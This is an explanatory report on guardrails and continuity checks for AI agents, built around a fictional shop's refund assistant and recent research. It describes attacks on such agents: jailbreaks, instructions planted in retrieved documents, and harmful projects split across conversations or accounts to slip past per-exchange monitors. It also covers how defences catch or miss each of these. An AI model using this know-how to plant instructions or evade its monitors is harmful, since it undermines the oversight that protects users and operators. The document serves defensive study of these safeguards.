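# Guardrails and Continuity Checks for AI Agents That Plan, Delegate or Remember

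## How agents differ from chatbots, and where checks can be placed

Guardrails and continuity checks are safeguards for AI agents. An AI agent is a large language model (a program that learns from text to produce more text) that runs in a loop, choosing an action, calling other software to carry it out, reading the result and choosing again. A plain chatbot only replies, so its mistakes have no effect until a person acts on them, but an agent may wrongly move money or delete a file before anyone has read its output.

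*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into one or more language models, a memory, a set of tools and the outside environment that the tools reach. A tool is a function the agent can call. Retrieval tools fetch information, for example by searching or reading a file, and execution tools change something, such as by sending an email or running a command. In a simple chatbot, the only path an attacker can use runs from the user's input to the model's output. Tools, memory and additional agents each add more paths.

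### The agent loop

Most agents work through roughly the same cycle:

1. The developer writes instructions that set out the agent's job, its limits and the tools available to it.
2. The surrounding software assembles the context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at once: the instructions, the user's request and whatever has happened in the task so far.
3. The software sends this text to the model, which produces more text. This is one model call.
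4. If the new text is a tool call, meaning a structured request such as "look up this order", the software runs the tool. If it is a final answer, the user receives it and the loop ends.
5. The software adds the tool's result to the context window.
6. The next model call begins, with a longer window than the last.

One task from start to finish is an episode, and the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results during it is the trajectory.

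The model retains nothing between calls. It appears to remember earlier steps in a task because the software resends the growing transcript each time. A limit stated only in the instructions therefore works only while they remain in the context window, and only as reliably as the model follows them. Putting the limit in a tool's code enforces it regardless of what the window contains.

### One assistant in four versions

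A fictional shop illustrates the differences. It has a refund assistant and two rules: any single refund over $100 needs a manager's approval, and no customer may receive more than $200 in refunds in a month.

The first version of the assistant only answers questions. When a customer asks whether she can return a kettle, the assistant answers from the shop's returns policy. It can misstate the policy, but it cannot issue a refund that violates it because it has no refund tool.

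The second version plans, which means it breaks a goal into steps, chooses their order and revises them as results come in. When a customer writes that half her order arrived broken, the assistant looks up the order, finds the price of each damaged item, works out what the shop owes and calls the refund tool. No developer wrote that sequence beforehand. Kim and colleagues place agents on a scale of flexibility that runs from simple chatbots, through workflows that a developer fixes in advance, to workflows that the model defines as it goes. They also distinguish the planner, which breaks the task into steps, from the actor, which executes them, though in simple agents one model does both.

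In the third version, one agent delegates a task, with some authority, to another agent. The assistant that talks to customers now passes each case to a payments agent, which is the only one that can call the refund tool. The payments agent never reads the customer's own messages and works from what the first agent wrote in the handover. Kim and colleagues see such multi-agent systems as a natural extension of the split between planner and actor.

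The fourth version remembers customers and open cases by keeping notes between conversations, so the woman with the broken kettle does not have to explain her problem again a week later. A note from one conversation can therefore affect a refund in a later one.

A shop could build an assistant that remembers but never delegates, or one that plans, delegates and remembers, so these versions are not successive stages.

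### What ends with the task and what survives it

The contents of the context window are working context, which is lost when the task ends. Persistent state is anything that outlasts an episode and can shape later action. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, includes not only memories but also lists of open tasks, permissions, credentials, audit records and the conditions that prompt an agent to act unasked. For example, a login token that still works a month after its owner meant it to expire is persistent state.

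An always-on agent, in their definition, is one whose policy (its way of choosing actions) at time *t* depends on state accumulated before *t*, beyond the current prompt or task. Running time doesn't matter, so an agent that runs continuously but resets between requests is episodic. An agent that starts only when a user opens a session is always-on if it acts on state carried over from earlier sessions.

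Ding and colleagues give three conditions that anyone can check against a real system:

- The agent has an identity that survives restarts, so that the same agent is recoverable after an interruption.
- It owns durable state that it can change, about users, tasks, tools or other agents.
- It can use that state in later action. Notes that it writes and never reads again do not count.

They add a requirement for cases where the state has real consequences. The system should be able to record what information it had, when it had it and why it acted, and to identify and repair state that later turns out to be bad. This requirement is not part of the classification, and many systems that meet the three conditions do not meet it.

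An agent that moves text between its context window and outside storage is always-on, because whatever it stores can return in a later session. MemGPT, which Ding and colleagues class as a memory-augmented agent, does this with a method borrowed from how operating systems manage memory. A very long context window does not by itself make an agent always-on, because somebody else supplies the text and the window's contents are not kept afterwards. Searching a fixed library of documents does not either, since the agent does not write to the library.

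The remembering refund assistant clearly belongs there too. The planning version is harder to classify. The $200 rule covers a month, so even an assistant that forgets everything between conversations has to look up earlier refunds in the shop's payment ledger. Strictly speaking, it is still episodic, because the ledger belongs to the shop and the assistant carries nothing of its own from one customer to the next. But its refunds are recorded in that ledger and change what later lookups return, so the shop would be wrong to call the assistant "stateless" and ignore the ledger.

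A designer reasoning about the safety of an episodic agent can focus mostly on a single episode, but for an always-on agent must also consider where each stored item came from and what that item may still authorise.

### How long a task an agent can finish

Much also depends on how long an agent can keep going without a person. The usual yardstick is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times human experts on a suite of tasks, runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the outcomes:

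P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs for the task, and *a* and *b* are fitted for each agent. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses one half, where log *t* = *a*/*b*.

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter post from that month, reported the result as roughly 16 hours. METR warns in its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To set an upper bound on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The confidence interval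 for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The hours in METR's time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. They are commonly misread as the time an agent worked alone, a reading METR explicitly rejects. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is only an indirect guide to unattended work. It is still informative, because METR's typical multi-hour task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that can be understood only by knowing what was tried before. Finishing such a task takes many steps that depend on one another, and an agent can take them all without a person checking any.

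On 20 November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to The Information, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models did much worse where success is a matter of judgement. They designed AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of them useful.

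Figures from everyday work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. In March the shares were 23% and 13%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data from OpenAI and Google prove that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates what agents do in practice.

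The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tasks agents can finish therefore seem to be getting longer quickly, but figures such as "16 hours" or "a week" seem too uncertain to plan around. A shop could not base its staffing plan on either figure anyway, because METR's original suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and a 50% success rate would be too low for a refund assistant.

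### Guardrails and continuity checks

A guardrail checks a single input, output or proposed tool call, and passes, blocks or corrects it. For the refund assistant, a few lines of code that run before the refund tool could block any call for more than $100 without a manager's approval.

A continuity check tests whether an agent's goals, limits, authority and stored state are still the ones that somebody approved, even after many steps, handovers and sessions. This report uses the term, which is not an established technical one, for three kinds of method that the literature treats separately. Trajectory-level monitoring examines a run as a whole. Constraint state is a record, kept with the task, of the limits in force. Persistent-state governance is the set of rules for what an agent may store, act on and revoke.

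The diagram shows where each check can go. Capitals mark the checks.

```
GUARDRAILS
  customer's message --> INPUT --> context window --> model call
  model call --> TOOL CALL --> tool --> result --> INPUT --> context window
  model call --> OUTPUT --> customer

CONTINUITY CHECKS
  first agent --> HANDOVER --> second agent
  model call --> MEMORY WRITE --> memory store
  memory store --> MEMORY READ --> context window of a later task
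  first message to last result, in order --> WHOLE TRAJECTORY
```

The input check appears twice because a tool's result is also an input. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who reach the agent only by placing instructions in a web page or document that it later retrieves. A filter on the customer's messages alone would miss these instructions.

A check at the handover compares the first agent's limits with those that reach the second. If a customer has already received $150 this month, the payments agent needs that figure as well as the new request. A check on a memory write tests whether a note may be saved, and a check on a memory read tests whether an old note still applies to the current customer and request. A check on the whole trajectory can compare everything the assistant did with what the customer asked for and what the shop allows.

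A check's position does not determine whether it is a guardrail or a continuity check. A filter that keeps card numbers out of the memory store operates on a memory write, but it is an ordinary guardrail because it needs only the text of the note. The refund tool, where the $100 check runs, could also have a check that adds each new refund to the customer's earlier ones and blocks the call once the total passes $200. This is a continuity check, because it could allow an $80 refund on the third of the month and block an identical one on the twentieth, depending on what the shop has refunded in between.

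## When input and output guardrails are enough

An input guardrail checks a message before it reaches the agent's model, and an output guardrail checks the reply before it reaches the customer. Some also return a written reason for their verdict. Neither type needs information about the agent's plans or past actions, so both are cheap and easy to add, and they are enough for some deployments.

### Rules, classifiers and model judges

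The simplest guardrail is a rule in ordinary code, such as a pattern that matches card numbers. A rule misses any case its writer did not foresee, but it always gives the same result for the same input and takes almost no time to run. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a rule-like gate on tool calls took less than about a millisecond per decision, although starting the program around it brought the median delay to 67.6 milliseconds.

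A trained classifier is a model, normally much smaller than the agent's own, that has learned from labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains guards that read a user's request together with the model's reply and return three yes-or-no labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the model refused it, and whether the reply is harmful.

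A model judge is a general-purpose language model that is given a plain-language policy and the text to check. A shop can change the judge's policy by editing a paragraph, whereas a classifier trained on the old policy may need retraining.

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which makes them slower. In tests by Liu and colleagues, most classifiers that answer directly took between 29 and 74 milliseconds, while guards that reason in writing first took between 425 and 792. Liu and colleagues scored each guard by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that are justified with the share of harmful items it catches. The best guard that reasoned in writing scored 83.95 out of 100, slightly below the best direct classifier at 84.52. Their own design, which reasons in the model's internal numbers and writes an explanation only when an auditor asks for one, scored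 84.91 and took 57 milliseconds.

Delay matters most when other steps have to wait for the guardrail. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Uber runs on both sides of its customer-facing agents. The agent does not start until the input check passes, and the customer sees nothing until the output check does. Uber therefore wants nine in ten checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Its judge produces a single token (a word or piece of a word), either "allow" or "block". About 93% of the text the judge reads is the same preamble every time, so the system can reuse most of the computation. In load tests on one accelerator chip, half of the checks finished within about 25 milliseconds and nine in ten within 61, not counting network delay.

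Another way to save money is a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and passes only suspicious items to a stronger one. Anthropic uses one against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training). The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers Claude already computes as it writes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing cost at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the previous system.

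These savings have drawbacks, as *Exstill* (2026) points out in a review of how the large AI companies screen their traffic. The strong classifier in a cascade never checks what the weaker one lets through. OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning-based check in parallel so that users do not have to wait for it, but the verdict can then arrive after the reply, too late to block it.

### How accurate they are

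Two rates describe a guardrail's accuracy:

detection rate = harmful items blocked / all harmful items

false-alarm rate = harmless items blocked / all harmless items

A guard's detection rate and false-alarm rate mean little in isolation, because either is easy to improve at the expense of the other. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4, a widely used open classifier, raised false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless prompts, the lowest rate among the four guards compared. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the same classifier scored lowest at spotting harmful requests. The two test sets differ, but together the results suggest that Llama Guard 4 raises few false alarms because it flags few prompts of any kind. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guard models, found the opposite problem in the ShieldGemma series and LlamaGuard-2, which catch a large share of harmful content but also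 flag a lot that is harmless.

Calibrating a guard to its task can matter more than its speed or size. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested guards on 607 messages from a single domain, 238 of them harmless. An unadapted general model blocked 85 of the harmless messages, while the study's own calibrated guard blocked one, with about the same delay.

Pal and colleagues found something similar when they changed only the information the judge had about the agent it was guarding. Their benchmark has 2,180 messages for four assistants that handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. With only a general description of the assistant, the judge caught 92.6% of overt attacks but 57.3% of out-of-domain requests, which are reasonable requests that belong to some other assistant. A list of permitted requests raised the second figure to 83.3%, and a refined list raised it to 93.5%, with no increase in false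 alarms. Pal and colleagues refined the list by studying the first version's mistakes, so 83.3% is the more cautious estimate. A list of forbidden requests on its own caught only 14.5% of out-of-domain requests, because nobody can list everything an assistant is not for.

The table lists these results alongside those from *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), which tests guards that look for instructions planted in legal contracts. The tests differ too much to rank the results.

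| Guard | Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with a general description of the agent | Pal and colleagues | 75.0% | 3.7% |
| Same judge with a refined list of permitted requests | Pal and colleagues | 95.3% | 3.6% |
| Small judge, with a larger one reviewing its alarms | *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* | 90.0% | 0.00% |
| General model without adaptation | *COGNIT-Guard* | 84.6% | 35.7% |
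| Calibrated guard | *COGNIT-Guard* | 98.4% | 0.4% |

Figures from live systems look better, but they come from the companies that run them. Uber reports that in production its guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2%. When Uber was choosing a model, the one it now uses let through 15% of a set of generic attacks. The difference may be because real attacks are cruder than test attacks, the lists have improved since, or the 2% is a share of all traffic rather than of harmful traffic. Uber also rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed its length limit, and the false-block figure seems to exclude these.

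*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers judged exchanges without blocking any. Anthropic describes this figure as the share of harmless queries refused, but a few of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the true false-alarm rate could be slightly lower. Testers Anthropic invited made 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability. These results are impressive, but the classifiers look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few ordinary messages resemble such requests.

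Suppose the shop's assistant receives 10,000 messages a month, ten of them hostile. With the better benchmark rates from Uber (95.3% detection and 3.6% false alarms), the guardrail would stop nine or ten of the hostile messages but also block about 360 messages from honest customers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it would block about five honest messages. Repeated attempts also help an attacker. If each hostile message has a 4.7% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifteen succeeds is 1 − 0.953^15, or about 51%. Attempts are rarely independent, though. An attacker who learns from each refusal would have a better chance, while suspending an account after three blocked messages would lower that chance.

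### The argument for checking each exchange

Ding and colleagues describe how designers usually reason about an episodic agent: if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised, the agent is well behaved. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, similarly grant that a check on the current request alone is "sufficient in principle" against someone who asks for something harmful directly. The following is a reconstruction of that reasoning, with its assumptions spelled out:

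1. A check can recognise any harm from a single input or output.
2. Every rule and grant of authority that matters is present and in force at the check.
3. Nothing from this episode shapes a later one.

Therefore, if the check is accurate, checking each exchange protects the deployment.

The argument is valid. Suppose some harm occurs. By premise 3, it did not come from an earlier episode, so it arose in this one. By premise 1, it was visible in some input or output, and by premise 2, the check had the rule that the harm broke, so an accurate check would have blocked it. No real check is perfectly accurate, so in practice we can conclude only that the remaining risk is the check's error rate. Whether the premises hold depends on the deployment.

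Premise 1 depends on how much counts as a single input. Anthropic's earlier system judged prompts and replies separately, and attackers got past it by making each look harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, which is less than half the rate. The new classifier needed about 50% more compute until the cascade reduced it. Premise 1 therefore holds for a single conversation if the conversation counts as one input. A check that had to read an account's whole history would be a continuity check.

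### Testing the premises on the question-answering assistant

The question-answering assistant has no tools or notes, so the worst it can do is say something wrong, such as telling a customer that she has 60 days to return a kettle when she has 30. An output check with access to the returns policy can catch that error by comparing that one reply with the policy.

The monthly limit is harder to check. Suppose a customer has already received $150 this month and asks whether the shop will refund another $80. The reply "Yes, you will get $80 back" breaks the $200 rule, but the check can't detect this from the conversation because the $150 appears only in the payment ledger. The shop could connect the check to the ledger, but it would be simpler to stop the assistant from promising specific amounts. The assistant can still explain the rules and refer the customer to staff. Premise 1 then holds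 because the shop has narrowed what the assistant may say. Uber's list of permitted requests is a similar idea.

Premise 2 is easy to satisfy at launch but can easily fail later. At Uber, applying a policy copies its lists into a fixed snapshot, and later edits do not affect the live system until someone approves and releases a new snapshot, which keeps unreviewed changes from reaching customers. But if the shop cut its return window from 60 days to 30 on a Monday and released the new snapshot on Friday, the check would approve wrong answers for four days. The check would have an outdated version of the rule, and evaluating the guardrail against the old policy would not detect the error.

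Premise 3 holds because the assistant forgets each conversation when it ends. Uber's guardrail adapts to past traffic, but only through people. An error found in production can prompt a new draft of the lists, which a reviewer must approve before it takes effect.

Even here, attacks that develop over several turns remain a gap. Pal and colleagues check each message and each reply separately, and they say they did not test such attacks. The shop's conversations are short, so an output check could read the whole conversation every time.

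### A fixed document store

Many assistants answer from documents that they can search but not change. The shop's assistant might search product manuals, the returns policy and suppliers' warranty terms. Premise 3 holds because the assistant writes nothing that a later customer could encounter.

The documents are also inputs, however, and a supplier could send the shop a warranty file with hidden instructions for the assistant. Premise 1 holds only if a guardrail reads the documents as well as the customers' messages. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* found that general language models caught about four times as many planted instructions as the best dedicated guards. The smaller of the two models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly flagged 80% of the harmless passages addressed to machines. Having the larger Claude Opus 4.8 check the passages Haiku flagged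 removed all of those errors, kept every planted instruction Haiku had caught, and cost 6.5 times less than using Opus for everything.

That cascade still missed one planted instruction in ten. In a fixed document store, a missed instruction stays in place and influences the answer given to every customer whose question retrieves that file. But because the documents don't change, the shop can check each one once, when it arrives, using a much slower and more careful check than Uber can run on live traffic. For a returns policy of a few pages, the best check is probably to have a person read it.

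"Fixed" in premise 2 means that the assistant cannot change the documents, but they can still be out of date. If last year's returns policy is still in the document store, the assistant can quote it faithfully, and an output check that compares the answer with its source will pass it. Ding and colleagues note that tests of retrieval systems ask whether the system used the evidence correctly, but when an agent builds its own store, one must also ask whether the evidence belonged there. Thatuestion applies to some extent to a shop with a fixed store too, and the shop can address it by removing old documents on a schedule. If the shop does this and screens the documents, input and output guardrails are enough for this kind of assistant.

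### A user who spreads one project over many conversations

Input and output guardrails can miss a harmful project even when the system keeps no memory between conversations. A user can divide the project into questions that each look acceptable, ask them in separate conversations and combine the answers elsewhere. Premise 3 still holds for the system, which carries nothing forward, but premise 1 fails because no single exchange contains the harm.

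In the shop, a customer might ask one day which refunds need a manager, another day when the month starts over, and on a third whether the shop wants photographs of the damage. Honest customers ask these questions too, but together the answers help someone plan a series of false claims that each stay below the limits. Sun and colleagues point out that a better classifier would not help, because an attacker and an honest customer can send the same request.

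Splitting a harmful project across separate sessions works much better against some models than others. *Magnet* (2026) tested this on nine models in two scenarios and found that the split projects succeeded 37.4% of the time on average, though splitting made no meaningful difference against some of the models. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that, at modest false-alarm rates, a monitor that read one context at a time caught nearly every attack that stayed within one context, but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts.

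The obvious remedy is to give the monitor a memory even though the agent has none. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the basic form, in which the provider keeps a user's past queries and replies under a stable account and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) supports this approach by showing that the guardrails had mostly lacked information. The same guardrails caught more harmful projects when they could also read related earlier queries. With five such queries, the strongest of the smaller guards did nearly as well as with perfect retrieval.

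Users who open several accounts are harder to deal with. Brown and colleagues group similar conversations from different accounts as they arrive. When a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model checks whether the conversations together form one attack. In simulated traffic, this method caught attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, though the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. It added almost no delay for roughly 99% of requests.

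Sun and colleagues are more pessimistic. They prove that a monitor can't distinguish three strangers who each ask for one piece of a project from one attacker using three accounts, if it works only from the requests, timing and account details and these are identical in both cases. It must either block the strangers or let the attacker through. Sun and colleagues also tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They required each defence to block no more than 1% of those harmless requests and no more than 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. On kinds of task that the defences were not previously exposed to, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

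The two sets of results are compatible. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations, where an attacker's requests have something in common that the other traffic lacks. Sun and colleagues removed that difference by filling the background with honest requests for the same things. Real traffic presumably falls between the two, and closer to the second case for knowledge that many people want. Sun and colleagues' proof also covers only what a provider can infer from its own request records. A provider that verifies identities, makes new accounts harder to get or controls how people use the answers has additional evidence.

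Whether this should worry an operator depends on what its users could assemble from separate answers. A check on each exchange is clearly not enough for a general-purpose model that can help with cyberattacks. The shop's assistant only repeats rules that the shop already publishes, so even a customer who asks many questions learns only what she could have read on the returns page.

### The case for stopping here

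There is a strong case for using only input and output checks in a deployment like the shop's. Two short checks per exchange add little delay and are easy to audit. For every interaction, Uber records the verdict, the agent, the boundary checked and the policy version. A reviewer who disputes a block needs only the text and that version, whereas reviewing a check that draws on months of stored state would require recovering the state as it was at the time.

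Adding checks can also make a system worse. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to their refined list of permitted ones, detection rose slightly, but false alarms more than doubled, from 3.6% to 8.2%, and overall accuracy fell. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that people asked to approve each action may tire of the repeated prompts, which would make each additional prompt less useful as a safeguard. Monitoring users across conversations requires identifying them, which reduces their privacy.

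Ding and colleagues argue for much more governance of stored state, but they also give the best version of the objection to it. The objection is that perhaps few systems track authority in detail because many agents serve one trusted user in a bounded setting, where fine-grained authorisation "would add cost without reducing risk". They reply that this fails wherever state is both retained and consequential, and that the failures they document occur in bounded settings too. They concede that their prescriptions do not apply where state really is ephemeral.

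That concession covers the question-answering assistant, but fewer other systems than the phrase "single-user, high-trust" suggests. A personal assistant with one trusted user may still keep a login token for months, and premise 3 then fails however much the user trusts it. The shop is protected because its assistant keeps no memory and can only reply. The shop would probably benefit more from spending any extra money on keeping the returns policy current than on a more elaborate monitor. Connecting the refund tool would change this, because the assistant would issue refunds between the request and the reply, and guardrails like Uber's do not inspect what an agent does during that time.

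## Planning: when each step is allowed but the sequence is not

Suppose a customer writes that three $90 chairs from her last order arrived broken. The planning version of the refund assistant looks up the order, confirms the prices and calls the refund tool three times. Each refund is under $100, so none needs a manager's approval, but together they total $270, which is $70 over the monthly limit. This can happen without anyone intending it, because one refund per broken item is the obvious plan.

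This breaks premise 1, that a check can recognise any harm from a single input or output. The third call looks just like the first and is wrong only because of the two earlier refunds. A more accurate check on that call alone would not help, because the call contains no information about those refunds. Designs for guarding a planning agent differ mainly in how much information about earlier steps they keep.

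### From single calls to a running total

The simplest tool-call check reads only the tool's name and its arguments, such as the amount and the customer number. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a policy layer that lets developers require a number to fall within a range, as the $100 rule does, or a file path to stay inside a given folder.

The guard in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) receives more information: the user's request, the written policy, a description of the tool and the part of the environment's state visible before the call. The policy lists permitted tools and resources and sets conditions on the arguments and the state. Every violation in the benchmark uses a permitted tool, for example by calling a transfer tool with too large an amount, so a guard cannot do well just by learning which tools are dangerous. Whether such a guard would stop the third chair refund depends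 on the visible state. If that state includes only the order, all three refunds pass.

A running total supplies the missing number:

| Refund | Amount | $100 check | Month's total if paid | $200 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chair | $90 | Pass | $90 | Pass |
| Second chair | $90 | Pass | $180 | Pass |
| Third chair | $90 | Pass | $270 | Block |

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* calls such counts budgets, and its policy layer can limit calls, retries and cost. These limits take a few lines of code and don't require a language model.

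A running total can still miss refunds that are in progress. If the agent sends all three calls at once, and the ledger records a refund only when the bank confirms it, the total is still $0 at each check and all three pass. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by recording a reservation before the tool runs. An action with an unknown outcome keeps its reservation and any quota it used, so the first two refunds would count toward the total when the third was checked, even if the bank was still processing them.

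Running totals are very reliable, but only for sequences that somebody thought of in advance. Suppose a lamp cost $180 and the agent refunds it in two payments of $90. Each payment is under $100 and the customer's monthly total stays under $200, yet the shop has refunded a $180 item without asking a manager. To catch this, the shop would need a total per item as well as per customer.

### Checks that receive the plan or the current state

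A check on the running total also acts late. The agent would pay for two chairs before the check blocked the third payment, leaving the customer with a partly settled claim. A check that received the agent's plan could add up the three amounts before the first payment and send the whole case to a member of staff.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails that each receive the conversation so far, the agent's current plan, and the proposed call with its arguments. One guardrail checks the arguments, another looks for a required call that the agent has skipped, and a third looks for redundant or irrelevant calls. If any of them finds a problem, the agent gets written feedback and can revise its plan. After two failed retries, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

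The benchmark has 580 scenarios in six areas of work, including customer service and finance. Without guardrails, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of them. With guardrails, it passed 30 of those 151 and failed only 2 of the 429 it had previously passed. Without guardrails, adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt made almost no difference for this model.

This is a good trade, but many of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts, so the result isn't mainly evidence about broken limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped write the scenarios, ran the guardrails and scored the results, although its scores agreed with human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases. The scenarios are short, averaging about two dependent steps, and the unguarded agent did worse on longer ones, scoring 82.3 on those with one step and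 51.2 on those with seven.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests a check with less information, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The check receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the next action, but not the earlier actions, and labels the next action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. In one task, the user wants to clear her YouTube history, but the browser's history also contains other sites. Deleting everything would complete the task but also delete records she didn't ask to remove.

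The best guard matched the human label on 79.9% of 324 actions, but on only 50.0% of the 58 that came from tasks with hazards like the YouTube one. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then attached this guard to a working agent on 45 such tasks. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, safe completions stayed at 28, and two runs ended because the guard kept rejecting the agent's proposals. With so few tasks, the drop of two could easily be due to chance.

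Missing history does not fully explain these results. A check on the current state needs no history if that state already records everything that matters, as the payment ledger does for the $200 limit. In the YouTube task, the entries at risk are in the same list as the ones to delete, so if a guard approves deleting everything, the cause is probably poor judgment rather than missing history.

### Rules over past events

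Some rules depend on the sequence of events, which the current state may not show. For example, the shop might want the assistant to refund an item only after looking up the order, and only once, even if the payment system responds slowly and the assistant tries again.

Sankar and colleagues built LeanGuard for rules of this kind. Developers write the policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. Before each tool call, the gate receives the call, a snapshot of the organisation's records and a journal of earlier events. A rule can require that a condition held at the previous relevant event, that some event has happened at least once, or that a condition has held ever since a particular event. It can also restrict the search to a time window or to one customer. The gate then decides as follows:

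allow = at least one applicable permit holds
  AND every applicable requirement holds
  AND no applicable prohibition holds
  AND every relevant rule could be evaluated

The last line means that missing data blocks the call. If the shop's ledger went offline, the assistant could not issue refunds. Text that the agent has read never counts as evidence, so a note that reads "the manager has approved this" would not satisfy a rule that requires approval. Sankar and colleagues prove that the running code's answer matches the policy's formal meaning for every possible history.

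They also describe a search for a similar call that the policy does allow. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70, the search can reduce the amount to 40 and prove that the new call is permitted. On replayed refusals, it found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 caused by wrong argument values. It could similarly reduce the refund for the third chair to $20. That would satisfy the limit, but the customer might prefer to speak to someone about the other $70.

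The main test used five Qwen models on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers in retail, air travel and telecoms. Without the gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and with it they executed none. The proof already implies that there would be none, so the gate's effect on task success is more informative. Success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate only refused calls. When it also returned the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, and the drop from 72.7% was not statistically significant.

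On DTap, a benchmark of deliberate attacks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the gate in this test let agents read records but not change them. The telecoms tasks give a fairer comparison because the ordinary ones rarely required changing records. There, attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%.

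The guarantee holds only if the policy is right, the records are accurate and every consequential call goes through the gate. It also covers only tool calls. In customer service and travel, attacks that did harm through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded episodes, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones. A shop with a perfect refund gate would still need a check on what the assistant tells customers.

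### What a gate can enforce in principle

The theory behind such gates is older than language models. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a policy. A monitor of this kind has information only about the steps so far. Schneider proves that it can enforce only safety properties, a technical term for rules that nothing bad ever happens. A rule P is a safety property if:

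every run that violates P has a finite beginning, and every possible continuation of that beginning also violates P

The run breaks the rule at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair the breach. The $200 limit fits this description, because once the shop has paid a customer $270 in a month, no later refund can bring the total down. Basin (2012) notes that rules granting access on the basis of past events also belong to this class. A gate on single calls can therefore deal with sequences, provided it keeps the right record of earlier calls.

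Schneider represents that memory as a security automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. His example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, and it needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". For the monthly limit, the state is the total T that a customer has received:

at the start of the month: T = 0
for a refund of amount a: if T + a ≤ 200, allow it and set T to T + a; otherwise block it

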